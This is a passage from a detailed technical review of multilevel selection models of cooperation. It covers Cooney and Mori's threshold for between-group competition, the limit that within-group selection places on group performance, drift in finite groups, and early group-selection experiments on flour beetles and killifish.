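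Games in which defection is not always the better choice give different results:

- **Stag Hunt (R > T > P > S).** Cooperating pays if enough others do. Groups above a certain share of cooperators move towards full cooperation by themselves, and any amount of competition between groups is then enough for cooperation to take over.
- **Hawk-Dove (T > R > S > P).** A rare cooperator does better than the defectors around it, so selection within groups leads to a stable mixture. Competition between groups can raise cooperation above that level, but only if λ exceeds a threshold. The payoff of the stable mixture takes the place of P in the formula.

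### Cooney and Mori's general result

Cooney's 2019 analysis left a gap. It showed that stable distributions with cooperators exist above the threshold, but not that populations reach them. Cooney and Mori closed the gap in 2022, and their proof also covers cases that do not come from a two-player game, such as models of early cells. It requires only that π and G change smoothly with x, that defectors have an advantage in every mixed group, and that all-cooperator groups replicate faster than all-defector groups. The threshold is

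λ* = θπ(1)/(G(1) − G(0)).

Here π(1) is a defector's advantage in a nearly all-cooperator group, and G(1) − G(0) is the replication advantage of an all-cooperator group over an all-defector group. The required strength of group competition rises with π(1) and with the scarcity of nearly all-cooperator groups, and falls as G(1) − G(0) grows.

The formula uses the values of π and G only at full cooperation and full defection, because groups spend nearly all their time close to one or the other. A group that starts with very few defectors stays close to full cooperation for a long time, and the fewer it starts with, the longer it stays. It then passes through the intermediate compositions in a roughly fixed time and stays close to full defection. The values of π and G at intermediate compositions can therefore multiply the number of groups by a fixed factor, but they cannot change the long-run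 growth rate.

Before subtracting the average growth rate, which applies to all groups, all-defector groups multiply at rate λG(0). Groups made up almost entirely of cooperators multiply at rate λG(1), but selection within groups depletes them at rate θπ(1). Cooperation persists if λG(1) − θπ(1) is greater than λG(0).

In the worked game with θ = 1, the cooperative rate at λ = 3 is 3 × 2.5 − 2 = 5.5, below the all-defector rate of 3 × 2 = 6. At λ = 5 it is 10.5, above the all-defector rate of 10. The average payoff in this game is highest, at about 2.56, in groups with 75% cooperators. But no group stays at 75%, so this peak does not lower the threshold, and even very strong competition between groups cannot keep the population at that mixture.

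Some initial distributions have no single exponent, because groups made up almost entirely of cooperators become scarce faster at some distances from full cooperation than at others. Cooney and Mori describe such distributions with an upper and a lower exponent. The lower one sets the threshold, so the survival of cooperation depends on the distances at which cooperative groups are relatively plentiful. Above the threshold, the share of cooperators keeps returning to some positive level, but the population never settles into a stable distribution.

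Cooney and Mori also let groups with different rules compete, and the kind with the highest long-run growth rate takes over. Suppose some groups in the worked game police their members, which cuts the temptation to defect, π(1), from 2 to 1 but lowers every group payoff by 0.1. With θ = 1 for both kinds, the policing groups win if λ is between 2.5 and 10. Below 2.5, unpoliced groups of defectors win because they avoid the 0.1 loss. Above 10, unpoliced groups with cooperators win because competition between groups is strong enough that the 0.1 loss outweighs the benefit of reducing temptation.

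The threshold applies to models in which a group's replication rate depends only on its own composition. If groups compete in pairs, a group's chance of winning also depends on its opponent. *Steady-State and Dynamical Behavior of a PDE Model of Multilevel Selection* (2024) conjectures a threshold for this case that also depends on the Hölder exponent near full cooperation.

### What takes the place of n and m

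Group size and the number of groups disappear from the formula because both go to infinity while the strengths of selection stay fixed. Leigh compared m with n because they determine how fast drift acts among groups and within them, but the limiting equation has no drift at either level. The balance depends instead on λ, which measures the speed of selection between groups, and θ, which measures the scarcity of the groups that this selection needs.

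In the condition for the donation game, θ/λ takes the place of n/m, but θ and λ are not group size and the number of groups. A population with more groups has a higher λ only if its groups also reproduce more often or compete more selectively.

The infinite size of the groups matters as well as their infinite number. If m grows without limit while n stays fixed, n/m goes to zero and the 2006 rule favours cooperation whenever b exceeds c. Drift in finite groups keeps turning some mixed groups into all-cooperator groups, which then spread. This never happens in infinitely large groups, so all the nearly cooperative groups must come from the initial distribution.

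The group size at which drift becomes negligible depends on the strength of selection. Suppose a group starts with half cooperators and defectors reproduce 1% faster. In the Moran process, cooperators take over the group by chance 49% of the time if it has 10 members, 38% if it has 100, 0.7% if it has 1,000, and effectively never if it has 10,000. The limiting equation therefore describes the viruses in an infected host much better than a troop of vervets.

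Applying the formula b/c > 1 + θ/λ to small groups can give a very misleading threshold. In the 2006 model with groups of ten and q = 0.001, a group splits about once every 100 generations, so λ is roughly 0.01. With a uniform start, the formula would then require b/c to exceed 101. The 2006 rule requires a ratio of only 2.25 with ten groups, and barely more than 1 with very many groups. The comparison is rough because groups split in one model and copy themselves in the other, but most of the gap arises because the formula leaves out drift.

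The ratio n/m remains in a second limit that Luo and Mattingly derived, in which selection weakens as groups become larger and more numerous, so chance still matters. *Two level natural selection with a quasi-stationarity approach* (2019) studies a limit between this one and the first. Even without weak selection, a finite population eventually becomes all cooperators or all defectors. Luo and Mattingly expect it to stay close to the stable mixture for a long time before that happens, and they expect this time to grow without limit as n and m increase.

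## 2018 to 2026: the limit that within-group selection sets on group performance

Cooperation persists once λ exceeds the threshold λ*, but groups may still perform worse than they could. A group's performance here means G(x), which in a game is its members' average payoff. Cooney and Mori showed that once the population has settled, average performance across all groups is

(λ*/λ)G(0) + (1 − λ*/λ)G(1).

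This is a weighted average of the performance of an all-defector group, G(0), and that of an all-cooperator group, G(1). At the threshold, all the weight is on G(0). As λ grows, the weight shifts towards G(1), so the average approaches G(1) but never exceeds it. Cooney and Mori call this limit the shadow of lower-level selection.

The limit matters when some mixture of cooperators and defectors outperforms a group of cooperators. In the game used earlier (R = 2.5, S = 1, T = 4.5 and P = 2), performance is

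G(x) = 2 + 1.5x − x².

Groups perform best with 75% cooperators, scoring 2.5625, while a group made up entirely of cooperators scores 2.5. If the initial distribution is uniform (θ = 1) and λ is above the threshold of 4, average performance is 2.5 − 2/λ. The shares of cooperators in the table come from Cooney and Mori's formula for the settled distribution.

| λ | Average performance | Average share of cooperators | Most common share |
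|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or less | 2.00 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 2.10 | 8% | close to 0% |
| 8 | 2.25 | 22% | 9% |
| 40 | 2.45 | 44% | 40% |
| 400 | 2.495 | 49% | 49% |

Even when competition between groups is extremely strong, the population gathers around 50% cooperators, well short of the best mixture. Groups with 50% cooperators score exactly 2.5, the same as groups with only cooperators. When competition is weaker, with λ below 24, average performance ends up lower than the 2.42 of the uniform population at the start.

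### Why the average stays below the all-cooperator value

In the limiting equation, no mixed group becomes more cooperative, so the only lasting source of groups with 75% cooperators is groups that had a higher percentage. The supply of groups with 75% cooperators therefore depends on groups very close to full cooperation.

Those groups must outperform the average to keep up their numbers. Selection within groups depletes them at the rate θπ(1) that appears in the threshold, and competition between groups replenishes them at λ times their lead over the average. These rates are equal in a settled population, so the average is θπ(1)/λ below G(1). In the example at λ = 8, the depletion rate is 2, so the lead is 2/8 = 0.25 and the average is 2.25, as shown in the table.

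Average performance can exceed 2.5 for a while, for instance if most groups start with 75% cooperators. But groups close to full cooperation then perform below average, so they are outcompeted by other groups while also losing cooperators. Once they become too rare to replace the declining mixed groups, average performance falls. Cooney and Mori proved that the limit also holds for populations that never settle, if performance is averaged over a long enough time.

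The same process explains why groups gather at 50% cooperators. When λ is large, average group performance is close to 2.5. A group whose share of cooperators falls from nearly 100% towards 50% performs better than average throughout the decline, so its descendants multiply. Once the share drops below 50%, the group performs worse than average and other groups replace it.

### When full cooperation is best

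The limit reduces group performance little if no mixture outperforms an all-cooperator group. Raising R to 3 and T to 5 in the example gives such a game. For a uniform start, the average is then 3 − 2/λ, or 2.95 at λ = 40, compared with 3 for the best possible group. The most common groups have 86% cooperators at λ = 40 and 99% at λ = 400. Strong competition between groups can bring the population arbitrarily close to the optimum.

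Whether a group does best with a mixture of cooperators and defectors depends on the total payoff to each pair of players. In the original example, two cooperators get 5 in total and two defectors get 4, but a cooperator and a defector get 1 + 4.5 = 5.5, so a few defectors raise the group's average payoff. Full cooperation is best whenever 2R is at least T + S.

Cooney, Levin and colleagues (2022), in *Evolutionary Dynamics Within and Among Competing Groups*, describe this as a departure from the donation game. Two cooperators each get b − c plus a synergy term, which is negative if the second cooperator adds less than the first. A mixture is best if the term is negative and its size is more than half of b − c. Subtracting 2 from every payoff in the example gives this game with b = 2.5, c = 1 and a synergy term of −1.

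In the donation game the synergy is zero, so full cooperation is always best. Average performance above the threshold is b − c − θc/λ. With b = 3, c = 1 and θ = 1, it is 1.875 at λ = 8, compared with a maximum of 2. The rule b/c > 1 + n/m applies to this game, so the shadow is not an objection to it. The shadow matters for activities with diminishing returns, where a group needs some members to contribute but gains little, or even loses, when everyone does.

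### Genes in early cells

Within-group selection limits group performance most when an even mix of cooperators and defectors is best for the group. Cooney, Rossine and colleagues (2021) examined such a case in *A PDE Model for Protocell Evolution and the Origin of Chromosomes*. A protocell is a hypothetical early cell, a membrane enclosing genes that copy themselves independently. Each cell in their model contains fast genes, which copy themselves at rate 1 + s, and slow genes, which copy themselves at rate 1, but the cell may need both to reproduce. The slow gene corresponds to the cooperator and the cell to the group.

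A cell with a share x of slow genes has performance x(1 − ηx), where η measures how much the two kinds of gene complement each other. At η = 0 the cell performs best with only slow genes, and at η = 1 it performs best with equal shares of both. The threshold is λ* = θs/(1 − η). The table gives λ* for θ = 1 and s = 1.

| η | Best share of slow genes | Best performance | Upper limit on the average | Where cells gather as λ grows | λ* |
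|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100% | 2 |
| 0.67 | 75% | 0.375 | 0.333 | 50% | 3 |
| 0.9 | 56% | 0.278 | 0.1 | 11% | 10 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0% | none |

A cell's performance follows a parabola as its share of the slow gene changes, so cells gather as far below the best share as the best share is below 100%. If the best share is 75%, they gather at 50%. If it is 50%, they gather at zero, and the slow gene disappears.

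At η = 1, the slow gene is lost no matter how strong competition between cells is. A cell with only slow genes performs no better than a cell with only fast genes. Cells that are nearly all slow therefore have no advantage to offset their losses, however much λ magnifies differences between cells. Cells with an even mix do much better, but the fast gene is already taking over within them. Any advantage for the fast gene, however small, produces this result.

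Cooney and colleagues found a solution by adding a third replicator, a slow gene joined to a fast gene, which would be a very simple chromosome. A cell that contains only these linked pairs has an even mix of the two genes, and copying the pairs keeps the mix even. A cell with only one kind of replicator can therefore have the best mixture. Such cells can act as the lasting source that all-slow cells could not be, because they clearly outperform all-fast cells. Cooney and colleagues showed mathematically that both genes can persist when linked pairs compete with fast genes. Simulations gave the same result when unlinked slow genes were also present.

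### Contests between pairs of groups

If groups fight or compete for the same territory, a group's success also depends on its opponent. *Steady-State and Dynamical Behavior of a PDE Model of Multilevel Selection* examines groups that meet random opponents at a fixed rate, and a copy of the winner replaces the loser.

If the chance of winning rises in proportion to the difference in performance, the model reduces to the earlier equation and the limit carries over unchanged. The paper concentrates on chances that do not have this simple form, such as

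½[1 + tanh(G(x) − G(y))],

which levels off as the difference between the groups grows. Here x is the group's share of cooperators and y its opponent's. In the running example, a group of cooperators beats a group of defectors 73% of the time.

The limit now applies to victories. In a steady state with cooperation, the average chance of beating an all-cooperator group is

½ − θπ(1)/(2λ).

For a uniform start in the example, this is 43% at λ = 14 and 47.5% at λ = 40, and it never reaches 50%. As before, this is because groups close to full cooperation must win more than half their contests to make up for the cooperators they lose.

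The evidence for this version is weaker. The formula holds if a steady state exists, but nobody has proved that the population reaches one. The paper proves that defectors take over if λ is low enough (below about 3.9 in the example) and conjectures that the actual threshold is about 4.3. In simulations of the same game with every payoff lowered by 1, cooperation appeared at the conjectured threshold. As λ increased, the average share of cooperators approached 50% instead of the optimal 75%.

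A Hawk-Dove game gave a similar result. Within-group selection alone led to 50% cooperators, but groups did best with 87.5%. Even strong competition between groups (λ = 384) raised the share of cooperators to only about 75%.

In a Stag Hunt, within-group selection sets no limit on group performance, because full cooperation is stable within groups and also best for them. The paper proves that when groups compete in pairs, any amount of competition between them is enough for cooperation to take over, provided that some groups start with enough cooperators to move towards full cooperation on their own. A rule that punishes defectors could therefore do more than stronger competition between groups, if it makes full cooperation stable within groups and a group of cooperators outperforms any mixed group.

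### Assortment and reciprocity

Other mechanisms that support cooperation inside a group might also ease this limit. Cooney (2020) tested several in *Assortment and Reciprocity Mechanisms for Promotion of Cooperation*. In the simplest, an individual plays against its own type with probability r and against a random group member otherwise. A defector among cooperators then sometimes plays against another defector, which lowers its expected payoff.

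This clearly makes it easier for cooperation to persist. In the donation game, Cooney, Levin and colleagues' condition is equivalent to

b/c > (λ + θ)/(λ + rθ).

With θ = 1 and weak group competition (λ = 0.1), the required benefit-to-cost ratio is 11 without assortment. With assortment (r = 0.2) but no competition between groups, it is 5. With both mechanisms it is 3.7, so together they can sustain cooperation at ratios where neither could alone. The same formula applies to indirect reciprocity, with r replaced by the probability that a cooperator recognises a defector by reputation and so refuses to help.

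The effect on performance is more limited. These are the values for the running example with θ = 1:

| r | Best share of cooperators | Best performance | Upper limit on the average | Where groups gather as λ grows | λ* | Average at λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 2.563 | 2.5 | 50% | 4 | 2.25 |
| 0.25 | 83% | 2.521 | 2.5 | 67% | 2.75 | 2.33 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 2.5 | 2.5 | 100% | 1.5 | 2.41 |

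At r = 0.5, full cooperation is best and the gap between the optimum and the upper limit has closed. Cooney describes this as overcoming the shadow. But the gap closes because the best performance has fallen to the limit, which has not moved. Mixtures did well because a cooperator and a defector produce more together than any other pair, and assortment makes such pairs rarer. (Cooney's paper states that the best group's payoff rises with assortment, but its own payoff function implies the opposite in this game.)

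Assortment is still useful when competition between groups is moderate. At λ = 8 it raises average performance from 2.25 to 2.41, because groups close to full cooperation lose cooperators more slowly. When λ is very large, those losses hardly matter and assortment adds almost nothing. Cooney and colleagues also conclude that, in general, assortment and reciprocity allow cooperation with less competition between groups but do not improve on what an all-cooperator group achieves.

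Giving each member a fixed set of neighbours inside the group can help or hinder cooperation. In a single group, cooperation can spread under some replacement rules if b/c exceeds roughly the number of neighbours, so fewer neighbours are better. When groups compete, however, having very few neighbours can hinder cooperation. At λ = 4 and θ = 1, having three neighbours raises the required b/c from 1.25 to 1.32 under one of these rules, and members gain from the arrangement only if they have more than eight neighbours. Under another rule, in which an individual reproduces first and its offspring then replaces a neighbour, fixed neighbours always make cooperation harder.

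### Demanding less of cooperators

Cooney and colleagues also let the amount of cooperation vary. In their game, a player's payoff is the partner's effort multiplied by (10 minus the player's own effort). Defectors make no effort. Groups do best if everyone makes an effort of 5, which gives each member a payoff of 25.

More demanding cooperation is worth more to the group but also increases the temptation to defect. If θ = 1, cooperators who make an effort of 5 can persist only if λ is above 1. At λ = 1 they disappear and performance drops to zero, while cooperators who make an effort of 2.5 survive and average performance is 12.5. At λ = 4, cooperators who make an effort of either 4 or 5 can survive against defectors, but average performance is 20 with an effort of 4 and only 18.75 with an effort of 5.

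The best effort is 5λ/(λ + θ), which approaches 5 as competition between groups becomes stronger. Economists call such a compromise a second-best solution. Strong competition can bring the population close to the optimum because, as with linked genes, a group does best when all its members are of the same type.

Ispolatov and colleagues show that when cooperation varies by degrees, average cooperation in an isolated group declines at a rate proportional to the variance in cooperation among its members. Cooperation therefore does not decline in a group whose members all cooperate to the same moderate degree, until mutation or migration introduces differences.

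### Models that keep mixtures

The limit follows from an equation in which selection only lowers the share of cooperators in a mixed group. It need not hold where another process, such as random division, raises that share again. Suppose a protocell has ten genes, three of them slow. It copies every gene once and divides at random into two cells of ten. The chance that one of them receives at least five slow genes is 14%. If the protocell instead has a thousand genes, 300 of them slow, the chance that at least half the genes in a daughter cell are slow is practically zero.

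Eörs Szathmáry and László Demeter used this effect in their 1987 stochastic corrector model, in which two complementary genes persist although one copies itself faster. Cell division keeps producing some cells with a good mixture of the two genes by chance, and competition between cells favours those cells. The number of genes per cell has to be moderate. With very few genes, a cell often loses one kind when it divides, and with very many, division creates too little variation to offset the fast gene's advantage.

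José Fontanari and Maurizio Serva used a version of Kimura's equation that includes drift and migration, and found that two perfectly complementary genes can form a lasting mixture at some strengths of selection, drift and migration. The equation without drift and migration rules this out, so the impossibility result for an even mix applies only to very large, isolated groups. Migration raises the threshold in the donation game, but it can help here because it brings back a type that a group has lost.

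The limit still matters for large groups despite these exceptions, because drift is weakest there and a mixture that depends on it becomes harder to maintain as groups grow. The finite version of the model that Traulsen and Nowak introduced has the same problem, even though it includes drift. Cooney and colleagues calculated how strong selection between groups must be, relative to selection within them, for cooperators to be more likely to take over than defectors. The required strength is inversely proportional to G(1) − G(0), so no finite strength is enough when all-cooperator and all-defector groups perform equally well. Groups in that model become uniform before they compete, so selection between groups cannot favor a mixture that performs better.

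### Defectors that keep the population alive

All these models hold the number of groups constant. Babajanyan, Wolf and colleagues (2026) let it vary in *The key role of cheaters in the persistence of cooperation*, and found that defectors can help cooperators survive. In their model, a group splits at random into two when it reaches K members. Defectors reproduce up to four times as fast as cooperators. At each time step, one group dies with probability μ, and groups with more cooperators are less likely to die.

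The number of deaths does not depend on the number of groups, so each group is safer when there are many. A small population must grow quickly to reach a safe size. With K = 10 and μ = 0.7, Babajanyan and colleagues' approximation implies that a population of cooperators tends to die out if it starts with fewer than about 44 groups. Defectors that reproduce four times as fast need only about 11 groups.

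Suppose a population starts with ten groups of cooperators and ten groups of defectors, and has room for 70 groups. Cooperation cuts a group's relative risk of death by 75%. If defectors reproduce only twice as fast as cooperators, their groups disappear early, and the remaining groups of cooperators are too few to survive. If defectors reproduce about 3.5 times as fast or more, their groups fill the available space, which makes every group safer. The groups of cooperators then replace the groups of defectors and persist. Simulations that began with mixed groups gave very similar results.

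The effect depends on how cooperation protects a group. In this model, cooperation shifts deaths onto other groups without reducing the total number of deaths. When cooperation lowered a group's risk regardless of what the other groups were like, cooperators' survival did not correlate with the presence of defectors. Babajanyan and colleagues also simulated a bacterial biofilm without assuming a constant number of deaths, and defectors again made it easier for cooperation to become established.

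This is no exception to the limit on group performance, because the mixture of cooperators and defectors is temporary. The population eventually becomes all cooperators, becomes all defectors, or goes extinct. Defectors affect whether any groups are left for cooperators to take over, but their earlier presence does not make the final groups of cooperators perform any better.

When space is limited, cooperators can displace defectors and then die out themselves. One set of simulations, with K = 20 and μ = 0.5, had room for 45 groups. By the same approximation, defectors need about 19 groups to sustain themselves and cooperators need about 75. Groups of defectors survived on their own, but when groups of cooperators were present, the cooperators displaced them and the whole population then died out.

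## Chance when groups are few

The equations behind λ* and the shadow of lower-level selection describe a population with infinitely many groups, where a kind of group that performs above average always becomes more common. With five groups, a single replacement can change the share of cooperative groups by 20 percentage points, and whether the share rises or falls is mostly luck. These random changes get smaller only as the number of groups, m, grows, so the equations are a poor description of a population with few groups.

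### One better group among five or a hundred

Suppose that one group of cooperators copies itself 10% faster than the other groups, which contain only defectors. Each copy replaces a random group. This is a Moran process with groups in place of individuals, so the group of cooperators takes over with probability

(1 − 1/1.1) / (1 − 1/1.1^m).

The last column of the table gives the reverse case, in which a single group of defectors takes over a population of cooperative groups.

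| Number of groups (m) | Better group takes over | Neutral chance | Ratio of the two | Worse group takes over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 1.2 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 1.5 | 0.063 |
| 20 | 0.11 | 0.050 | 2.1 | 0.017 |
| 100 | 0.091 | 0.010 | 9.1 | 0.000007 |

Selection multiplies a lone better group's neutral chance of taking over by 1.2 when there are five groups and by 9 when there are a hundred. The lone group usually disappears in either case, and more often among a hundred groups because it starts as a smaller share of the population. The benefit of having many groups is clearer when the starting shares are equal. If two of five groups are cooperative, cooperators have a 46% chance of taking over, compared with 40% without any advantage. If 40 of 100 are cooperative, the chance is 98%.

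Having many groups also helps cooperation persist once it has spread. Suppose that a single uncooperative group occasionally appears in a fully cooperative population, and that a single cooperative group appears equally often in a fully uncooperative one. A population of five groups would then be cooperative 59% of the time, and a population of a hundred groups 99.99% of the time.

The difference comes from how long drift takes. A group generation is the time in which each group copies itself once, on average. Without selection, a lone group that takes over does so in about four group generations when there are five groups and 99 when there are a hundred. An advantage of 10% compounds to a factor of 1.1⁴, or 1.46, over four generations, and to more than 12,000 over 99. These factors also equal the better group's chance of taking over divided by the worse group's.

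This leads to a rule of thumb: selection between groups is reliable only if the group advantage times the number of groups is well above one. In the example, the product is 0.5 with five groups and 10 with a hundred. In *Two level natural selection with a quasi-stationarity approach*, the mathematician Aurélien Velleret gives a formula for the takeover chance that depends on this product, a:

(1/m) × a / (1 − e^(−a)).

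The factor multiplying 1/m is 1.05 at a = 0.1, 1.6 at a = 1 and 10 at a = 10. The formula assumes a small advantage and many groups. When groups are few, even a group with a large advantage can fail by chance. For example, if one of five groups copies itself twice as fast as each of the others, it still has a 48% chance of failing to take over.

### Drift among groups and drift within them

Drift among groups weakens selection between them, but drift within groups can strengthen it by turning some mixed groups into all-cooperator groups, which then have an advantage over the rest.

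Both effects appear in the following example. Every group starts with half cooperators, and defectors reproduce 5% faster. Groups exchange no migrants and copy themselves so rarely that each becomes uniform first. All-cooperator groups then copy themselves 10% faster than all-defector groups. The Moran formula gives these chances:

| Members per group (n) | A given group becomes all cooperators | Cooperators take over, 5 groups | Cooperators take over, 100 groups |
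|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44% | 49% | 98% |
| 100 | 8% | 9% | 52% |
| 1,000 | 3 in 100 billion | practically never | practically never |

If groups had no effect on each other's success, the chance of a cooperative takeover would equal the figure in the second column. With five groups of ten, the group advantage therefore raises the chance only from 44% to 49%. With a hundred groups of ten, the group advantage makes a takeover almost certain. In groups of a thousand, the number of groups hardly matters, because drift almost never produces an all-cooperator group.

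Velleret combines the two levels in one condition for populations with many more groups than members per group. If selection is weak and groups become uniform before they compete, evolution tends towards cooperation when

(group advantage) × m > (individual disadvantage) × n.

In the donation game, the group advantage is proportional to b − c and the individual disadvantage to c. The condition is then m(b − c) > nc, which is the 2006 rule b/c > 1 + n/m. (The exact version of that rule, with m − 2, also allows for drift among a small number of groups.)

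The number of groups, m, multiplies the group advantage, and group size, n, multiplies the individual disadvantage, so a small group advantage can outweigh a larger individual disadvantage. Suppose that defectors reproduce 5% faster than cooperators within groups of ten, while all-cooperator groups reproduce 1% faster than all-defector groups. With a hundred groups, a single cooperator is 1.25 times as likely as a neutral mutant to take over the population, but with five groups it is only 0.81 times as likely.

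### The Hölder exponent of a finite set of groups

For a finite set of groups, the exponent θ is zero if at least one group has no defectors and infinite if every group has some.

In a population of five groups of 20 members, with 19, 16, 12, 6 and 2 cooperators, every group contains a defector, so θ is infinite. Luo and Mattingly show that when every group in a finite set contains a defector, all the groups decline towards full defection, however strong the competition between groups (λ) is. If just one of the 100 individuals were different, and the only defector in the first group were a cooperator, θ would be zero and cooperators would take over at any λ above zero.

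In a real population of five groups, drift makes it unsafe to predict either that cooperation will disappear or that cooperators will win. Drift within a small group can eliminate defectors even though they reproduce faster. If defectors reproduce 5% faster, a group with 19 cooperators and one defector has a 92% chance of becoming all cooperators, provided that no other group replaces it first. In a group of 2,000 with the same proportions, the chance is 0.8%. Because of drift among groups, an all-cooperator group with a 10% advantage over four groups of defectors still dies out 76% of the time.

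Even when the limiting equation predicts the final state correctly, the population may be far from that state for a long time. Luo and Mattingly point out that a tiny share of nearly all-cooperator groups can lead to a large but temporary rise in cooperation. In Luo's model with λ = 1, if 99% of groups contain only defectors and the other 1% have 99.99% cooperators, average cooperation rises from 1% to about 82% before it falls to zero. The peak comes after about 7 units of time, or 700 generations if defectors reproduce 1% faster than cooperators.

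### Keeping chance at both levels

Mathematicians have found limits for large populations that do not remove chance. The limit that Luo and Mattingly derived weakens selection as the population grows. The individual advantage of defectors, s, shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and the group advantage of cooperators, r, shrinks in proportion to 1/m. The products ns and mr therefore stay fixed, as does the ratio n/m. (Luo and Mattingly write θ for n/m here, but this θ has nothing to do with the Hölder exponent.)

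The result is a Fleming–Viot process, a random process that tracks a whole distribution instead of a single number. In a version with a finite number of very large groups, each group is a point on a line from 0, all defectors, to 1, all cooperators. The points move randomly because of drift and tend towards 0 because defectors reproduce faster. Occasionally a point jumps to another point's position, which represents a copy of the second group replacing the first. Groups nearer to 1 are copied more often.

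Luo and Mattingly proved that the model of individuals and groups converges to this process, but they did not derive a threshold for cooperation from it. The product mr is the same quantity as in the rule of thumb. It is 0.5 for five groups with a 10% advantage and 10 for a hundred groups with the same advantage. The limit assumes large m, so it is at best a rough guide to a population of five groups.

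Dawson (2018), in *Multilevel mutation-selection systems and set-valued duals*, studied a broader family of models that can include migration, mutation and more than two types. Dawson's main tool is a dual process, which works backwards in time. To find the chance that a random individual will be a cooperator at some future date, it traces which earlier individuals and groups could determine that individual's type. The long-run results for two types depend on where drift acts:

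| Drift within groups | Drift among groups | Other conditions | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No migration or mutation | Cooperation depends on groups that start near full cooperation |
| Yes | No | No migration or mutation; all groups start with the same mix | Cooperators take over with any group advantage |
| Yes | No | Migration, no mutation | Cooperators take over if the group advantage exceeds a critical value |
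| No | Yes | Migration, no mutation; no group starts with only cooperators | Cooperators disappear, however large the group advantage |
| Yes | Yes | No mutation | One type takes over, and chance affects which |

Drift within groups removes the dependence on θ. If all groups start with the same mix and nothing inside them is random, they remain identical and selection between them has nothing to act on. With drift, they become different even from an identical start. Migration then works against these differences, which is why a critical value appears. For small numbers of cooperators, Dawson recovers Kimura's condition in the form

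(group advantage) × (drift within groups) > (individual disadvantage) × (migration).

The fourth row describes the worst combination for cooperators. Groups are too large for any of them to become all cooperators by drift, and the replacement of groups is still random. Drift among groups then removes the differences between them faster than selection can act on those differences, while defectors keep spreading within each group.

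When drift acts at both levels and there is no mutation, one type eventually replaces the other. Dawson's method gives each type's probability of winning, but not as a simple formula in n and m. Dawson also proved that, with mutation in both directions and drift among groups, the probabilities of the population's possible states eventually settle to the same values from any starting point. A population that starts with no nearly cooperative groups is therefore not permanently worse off, although the theorem does not give the expected level of cooperation or how long the starting point matters.

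### Keeping drift only within groups

Velleret studied a limit between the Fleming–Viot process and Luo's equation, without migration or mutation. This limit keeps drift within groups but removes drift among them, which makes the long-run outcome much easier to calculate.

The calculation treats slower copying as a higher rate of loss. All-defector groups and all-cooperator groups each have a fixed loss rate. Mixed groups are also lost when drift turns them into uniform groups. As their number declines, the groups that remain mixed settle into a distribution with a stable shape, called a quasi-stationary distribution, so mixed groups also have a single loss rate.

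The kind of group with the lowest loss rate determines the outcome:

- **All-cooperator groups have the lowest rate.** Cooperators take over from any start that includes some cooperators, no matter how strong selection within groups is.
- **Mixed groups have the lowest rate.** Cooperators and defectors coexist permanently, provided that some groups start out mixed.
- **The two kinds of uniform group tie for the lowest rate.** Mixed groups disappear, and the final proportions depend on the start.

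Velleret proved that, with any fixed amount of drift, strong enough competition between groups maintains a mixture whenever mixed groups perform best. Permanent coexistence is therefore possible even in some cases where the limiting equation rules it out.

The prediction that cooperators take over is less secure than it appears, because the model still assumes infinitely many groups. In groups of a thousand that start with half cooperators, drift produces an all-cooperator group about three times in 100 billion. In the model, these groups start as a tiny share of the population and grow until they dominate. A population of a hundred groups would almost certainly contain no all-cooperator group.

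Velleret tested this problem numerically by setting very small shares to zero. When drift was weak, removing shares as small as 10⁻²⁰ could delay the rise of cooperation or prevent it. The test is rough because its results depend on how finely the simulation divides time and group composition, but it shows that the predicted takeover can rely on groups too rare to exist in any real population.

With somewhat more drift, the takeover was much more robust. In some simulations, all groups started with the same intermediate mix of cooperators and defectors. Cooperation first declined, but then the groups' mixes diverged and selection between groups reversed the decline. One such run had a level of drift equivalent to groups of about 5,000, if each member reproduces once per unit of time. Groups this large cannot become all cooperators by drift alone when defectors reproduce 10% faster, as they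 did in this run. But competition between groups was strong enough that groups multiplied once they had become slightly more cooperative by chance, without needing further drift. Velleret expects real populations with many groups to behave similarly, but had not yet checked this by simulating finite numbers of groups.

Velleret also conjectures that with very many groups, defectors almost never replace an established population of cooperators, even if groups are still mixed when they compete. If groups are very large, cooperators almost never replace established defectors either. Large populations would then tend to keep whatever type they already have. This tendency is much weaker in a population of five small groups. In the earlier example, a single worse group took over the population 16% of the time.

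### Few replacements, few occasions for selection

Selection between groups can act only when a group copies itself or dies. In the example of one better group among five, that group has a 21.6% chance of producing the next copy, compared with 20% if it had no advantage. After a handful of replacements, an observer could not distinguish this advantage from luck.

How often replacements occur depends on the number of groups and how long each one lasts. In the 2006 model with groups of ten and q = 0.001, a group splits about once every 100 generations. Five groups therefore produce one replacement every 20 generations, while a hundred groups produce one per generation.

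When all groups are uniform, more frequent replacement does not improve the better group's chance of taking over. Among five groups, that chance is 0.24 whether groups last 20 generations or 1,000, and only the waiting time changes. When groups are mixed, however, defectors spread within them during the wait. Suppose that five large groups each start with 90% cooperators and last 1,000 generations on average, so that one replacement occurs about every 200 generations. If defectors reproduce 1% faster, the share of cooperators in each group falls to 55% by the first replacement and to 14% by the second.

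## Experiments and field estimates since the 1970s

Experimenters can replace groups every few weeks in the laboratory, whereas in nature it may take many generations for one group to replace another. Michael Wade began doing this with flour beetles in the 1970s, and groups also responded to selection in most later experiments. Few of these experiments measured b and c, and none varied the number of groups while holding everything else constant.

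### Flour beetles and killifish

Wade published first results in 1976 and a longer study in 1977. Each line of red flour beetles had 48 populations, each founded by 16 adults. After 37 days Wade counted the adults. In the line selected for large populations, the largest population supplied as many new groups of 16 as it could, then the second largest, and so on until there were 48 again. A population of 160 beetles could found ten groups, so five populations of that size could supply the whole next round. In another line, Wade used the same procedure but started with the smallest population.

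Wade used two kinds of control. In one, every population founded its own successor, so selection acted only within populations. In the other, he chose the parent populations at random, which kept the cycle of extinction and founding but made it independent of population size. The selected lines diverged from the controls within three or four rounds, at times by more than 200%. The random control shows that extinction and refounding alone do not explain why the selected lines moved in opposite directions.

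Baer, Travis and Higgins (2000), in *Experimental evolution in Heterandria formosa, a livebearing fish*, selected tanks of least killifish for high or low numbers of fish and found no response. They maintained eight lines of four tanks each. Every six weeks they chose the two tanks with the most fish in half of the lines and the two with the fewest in the others, then mixed the fish from the chosen tanks in each line and spread them over four tanks again.

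| | Wade's beetles | Killifish |
|---|---|---|
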